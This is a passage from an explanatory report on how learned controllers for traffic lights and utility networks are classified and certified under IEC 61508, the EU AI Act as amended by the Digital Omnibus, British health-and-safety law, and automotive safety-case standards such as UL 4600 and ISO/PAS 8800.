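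Some approved medical products rely on a learned component for the decision itself, though they go through a different kind of approval. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and decides without a doctor whether a diabetic patient should see an eye specialist. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease. Missing one case in eight is too high a failure rate even for SIL 1, which allows one failure in ten demands. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, whereas an IEC 61508 assessor must hold a product to the level set in the risk analysis.

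### What the AI Act counts as a safety component

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the current definition, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

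The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The exception does not mention property, although the definition of a safety component does. The supplier of a learned voltage controller that could at worst wear out transformers might therefore argue that the controller only optimises performance and is not a safety component. The supplier of a controller that could injure someone cannot make that argument.

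The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify infrastructure AI as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes systems that only inform or optimise. An EU country must also have identified the operator as a critical entity under a 2022 directive on resilience, so the same signal network could be high-risk in a capital but not in a small town. A supplier may not know its customer's status, but the customer can require compliance in the contract without revealing it. Adding a human supervisor doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

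The European Commission also lists examples, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), another law firm's summary, sorts many of them. The last column applies the usage levels of TR 5469 for comparison:

| System | Draft classification | Likely usage level |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | High-risk | A1 or C, depending on the equipment around it |
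| Traffic analysis that doesn't directly trigger changes | Not high-risk | C or D |
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk | A1 or A2 |
| Demand forecast, with safety functions handled separately | Not high-risk | C or D |
| Forecast of grid imbalances whose errors can affect stability | Not high-risk | C |

On this reading, VivaCity's controller in Manchester would be high-risk if it ran in an EU city with critical-entity status, and Google's Green Light would not. The last row shows where the Act and the technical report differ. The Commission exempts the imbalance forecast because it sees no direct link to harm, but a certifier who follows TR 5469 still has to deal with the extra demands the forecast places on load shedding.

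The examples are not fully consistent. A system is high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for an operator to check, and many products would fit both descriptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are also not binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the Omnibus changed the law, and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

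### A controller behind a certified monitor

Suppose the owner of the crossroads is a critical entity, and the network works behind the certified safeguarding unit and a conventional limiter. The supplier can argue that the network's purpose is to move traffic and that other equipment provides the protection. The draft guidelines partly support this argument, since assessors following them would consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm.

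The second half of the definition is the difficult part for the supplier, because it concerns the effects of a failure rather than the component's purpose. The European Commission's chapter on regulated products gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The chapter explains endangerment as an increase in hazard and requires more than a theoretical possibility.

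The demand rate shows whether the hazard rate has increased. As calculated earlier, a worse network can raise the hazard rate a hundredfold even when the monitor works exactly as certified, and a supplier would struggle to call that increase theoretical.

The usage level is therefore a reasonable test of whether a network is high-risk, though no court has adopted it. If the supplier can justify level D for every hazard that could injure someone, a network failure changes none of those risks, and the case against high-risk status is strong. At level C, a failure does change the risk, and the Commission's example of AI that adjusts traffic lights also supports high-risk status. A network that is the only thing keeping cars off a railway crossing is a safety component on any reading of the law.

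A supplier that concludes its system is not high-risk should record its reasons and the equipment they depend on, such as a limiter. If the city later removes the limiter to improve traffic flow, the reasons may no longer hold.

### Dates and procedure

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

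| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including traffic and utilities (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already had in use before 2 December 2027 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the first two dates, and McCann FitzGerald gives the third. The rules are more lenient for a private grid operator than for a city. If the operator's controller is in use before December 2027, the high-risk rules don't apply to it until someone significantly changes its design.

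It is an open question whether yearly retraining counts as such a change. If the layout, reward and purpose stay the same, the operator can fairly argue that it doesn't. For a controller already under the high-risk rules, the Act has a separate concept of substantial modification, which excludes changes that the supplier planned in the original assessment. The model change protocol that TR 5469 recommends could record that plan. The Act is more lenient here than IEC 61508, which treats even a planned retraining as a modification that needs its own impact analysis.

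Suppliers of high-risk traffic and utility systems can mostly assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, they check their own quality management and technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark. The article has since been amended, so suppliers need to check the current text before relying on this. A utility that trains a controller and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider, so it has these duties.

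Luxembourg wants an independent test institute to certify the safeguarding unit, a conventional device whose rules anyone can read, but EU law would accept the supplier's own signed declaration for the neural network in front of it.

### Whether IEC 61508 gives a legal presumption

A supplier with a SIL 3 certificate under IEC 61508 still has to show compliance with each requirement of the EU AI Act. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies develop harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies only if the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. IEC 61508 was not written for the AI Act, and its adoption as a European standard, EN 61508, doesn't make it a harmonised one.

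The standards that could give this presumption are late. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development that month, according to European Parliament Research. A supplier can rely on the new standard for the presumption only once it is listed in the Official Journal. If the delays continue, the Commission may issue common specifications, which would give the same presumption.

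Under Article 42, an AI system trained and tested on data from its intended setting is presumed to meet the Act's requirement on local conditions, whether or not it follows any standard. A network trained on recordings from one junction, or on a simulator that reproduces it, could qualify at that junction. A single network for 5,000 junctions would need data that reflect all of them.

Work done for IEC 61508 still saves effort, as this comparison shows:

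| Requirement of the Act | What an IEC 61508 file contributes | What the supplier has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Hazard analysis and evidence of risk reduction | Risks to fundamental rights, for example if one neighbourhood always waits longest |
| Testing | Tests against the safety requirements | Probabilistic thresholds set before testing |
| Data | Little, because the standard assumes a written specification | Origin, gaps, biases and local relevance of the data |
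| Human oversight | Operating procedures | Means for staff to understand and override the AI |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Hardware reliability and software verification | Declared accuracy and protection against manipulated training data |

The Act also deals with blackouts more directly than IEC 61508. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. If a learned controller caused a blackout and generator fumes killed a family, as they did in Galicia, the provider would probably have to report it. The blackout alone might not qualify, because the definition covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible.

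### British law as a contrast

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public from the risks of their business, so far as is reasonably practicable. If HSE prosecutes, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The duty doesn't depend on whether the controller contains AI, whether anyone classifies it as a safety component, or whether the operator is on a list of critical entities.

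IEC 61508 carries more weight in this system, although it creates no formal presumption here either. HSE treats it as a benchmark of good practice for control systems, so an owner who departs from it needs a good explanation. For example, a gas company's learned pressure controller and backup regulator might share one pressure-sensing line, as the regulators did in the Merrimack Valley. A second line would cost little compared with an explosion, so after an accident the company would struggle to defend leaving it out, even if the controller was certified.

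### What an assessor could borrow from road vehicles

The car industry has had to deal with learned components that no monitor can fully contain, such as the software that recognises pedestrians. Two of its documents call for a safety case where IEC 61508 would call for a grade.

UL published the first edition of UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, in 2020. It lists the topics that a safety case for a self-driving vehicle has to cover, from sensors and maintenance to the behaviour of other road users, and developers have to justify any they leave out. UL doesn't prescribe particular methods or a failure rate, and it warns in the preface that conformance doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

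ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with a lifecycle for learned components. The lifecycle includes requirements for data, training, verification and monitoring in use, and a safety argument based on all of these. ISO 26262's integrity levels still apply. AMLAS produces a similar argument for the learned component alone.

A manufacturer can sell the same SC 3 unit to a thousand cities, but a safety case covers a particular use in particular surroundings. If a railway reopens beside the crossroads, the safeguarding unit keeps its SC 3 grade, but the safety case for the junction has to cover traffic queuing on the track. This dependence on surroundings is an advantage when the safety case is for a learned controller, because most of the controller's hazards come from the traffic and equipment around it.

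The most useful thing to borrow is UL's safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. An assessor could ask for these at the crossroads:

| Claim | Evidence before installation | Indicator on the street |
|---|---|---|
| The network issues at most one dangerous command in 1,000 hours | Trial operation behind the monitor | Commands that the monitor blocks |
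| No one waits more than two minutes | Calculation from the limiter's timers and the minimum greens | Longest wait in each day's log |
| Cars cross the stop line every 2 seconds | Video recordings from the junction | Average gap, measured every month |

Each indicator needs a limit and a response. A fleet of 5,000 junctions that just meets the first claim would produce an average of 120 blocked commands a day, with a standard deviation of 11. A count above 153 is more than three standard deviations too high, so the claim has probably failed and the owner has to recalculate the hazard rate. A single wait of more than two minutes refutes the second claim, because the limiter was supposed to make such a wait impossible.

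In a safety case, the supplier chooses the claims and writes the argument, and a well-written argument can hide a missing hazard. Grades share this weakness only partly. An assessor can counter it by asking what observation would prove each claim wrong and searching the logs for that observation. Safety cases also lack a common scale, so a buyer can't easily compare two suppliers.

None of this replaces the SIL 3 certificates that Lauf and Luxembourg require. An assessor can use a certificate for the conventional monitor and a safety case for the junction as a whole. The safety case would then have to justify the demand rate that the network places on the monitor, which the monitor's certificate doesn't cover.
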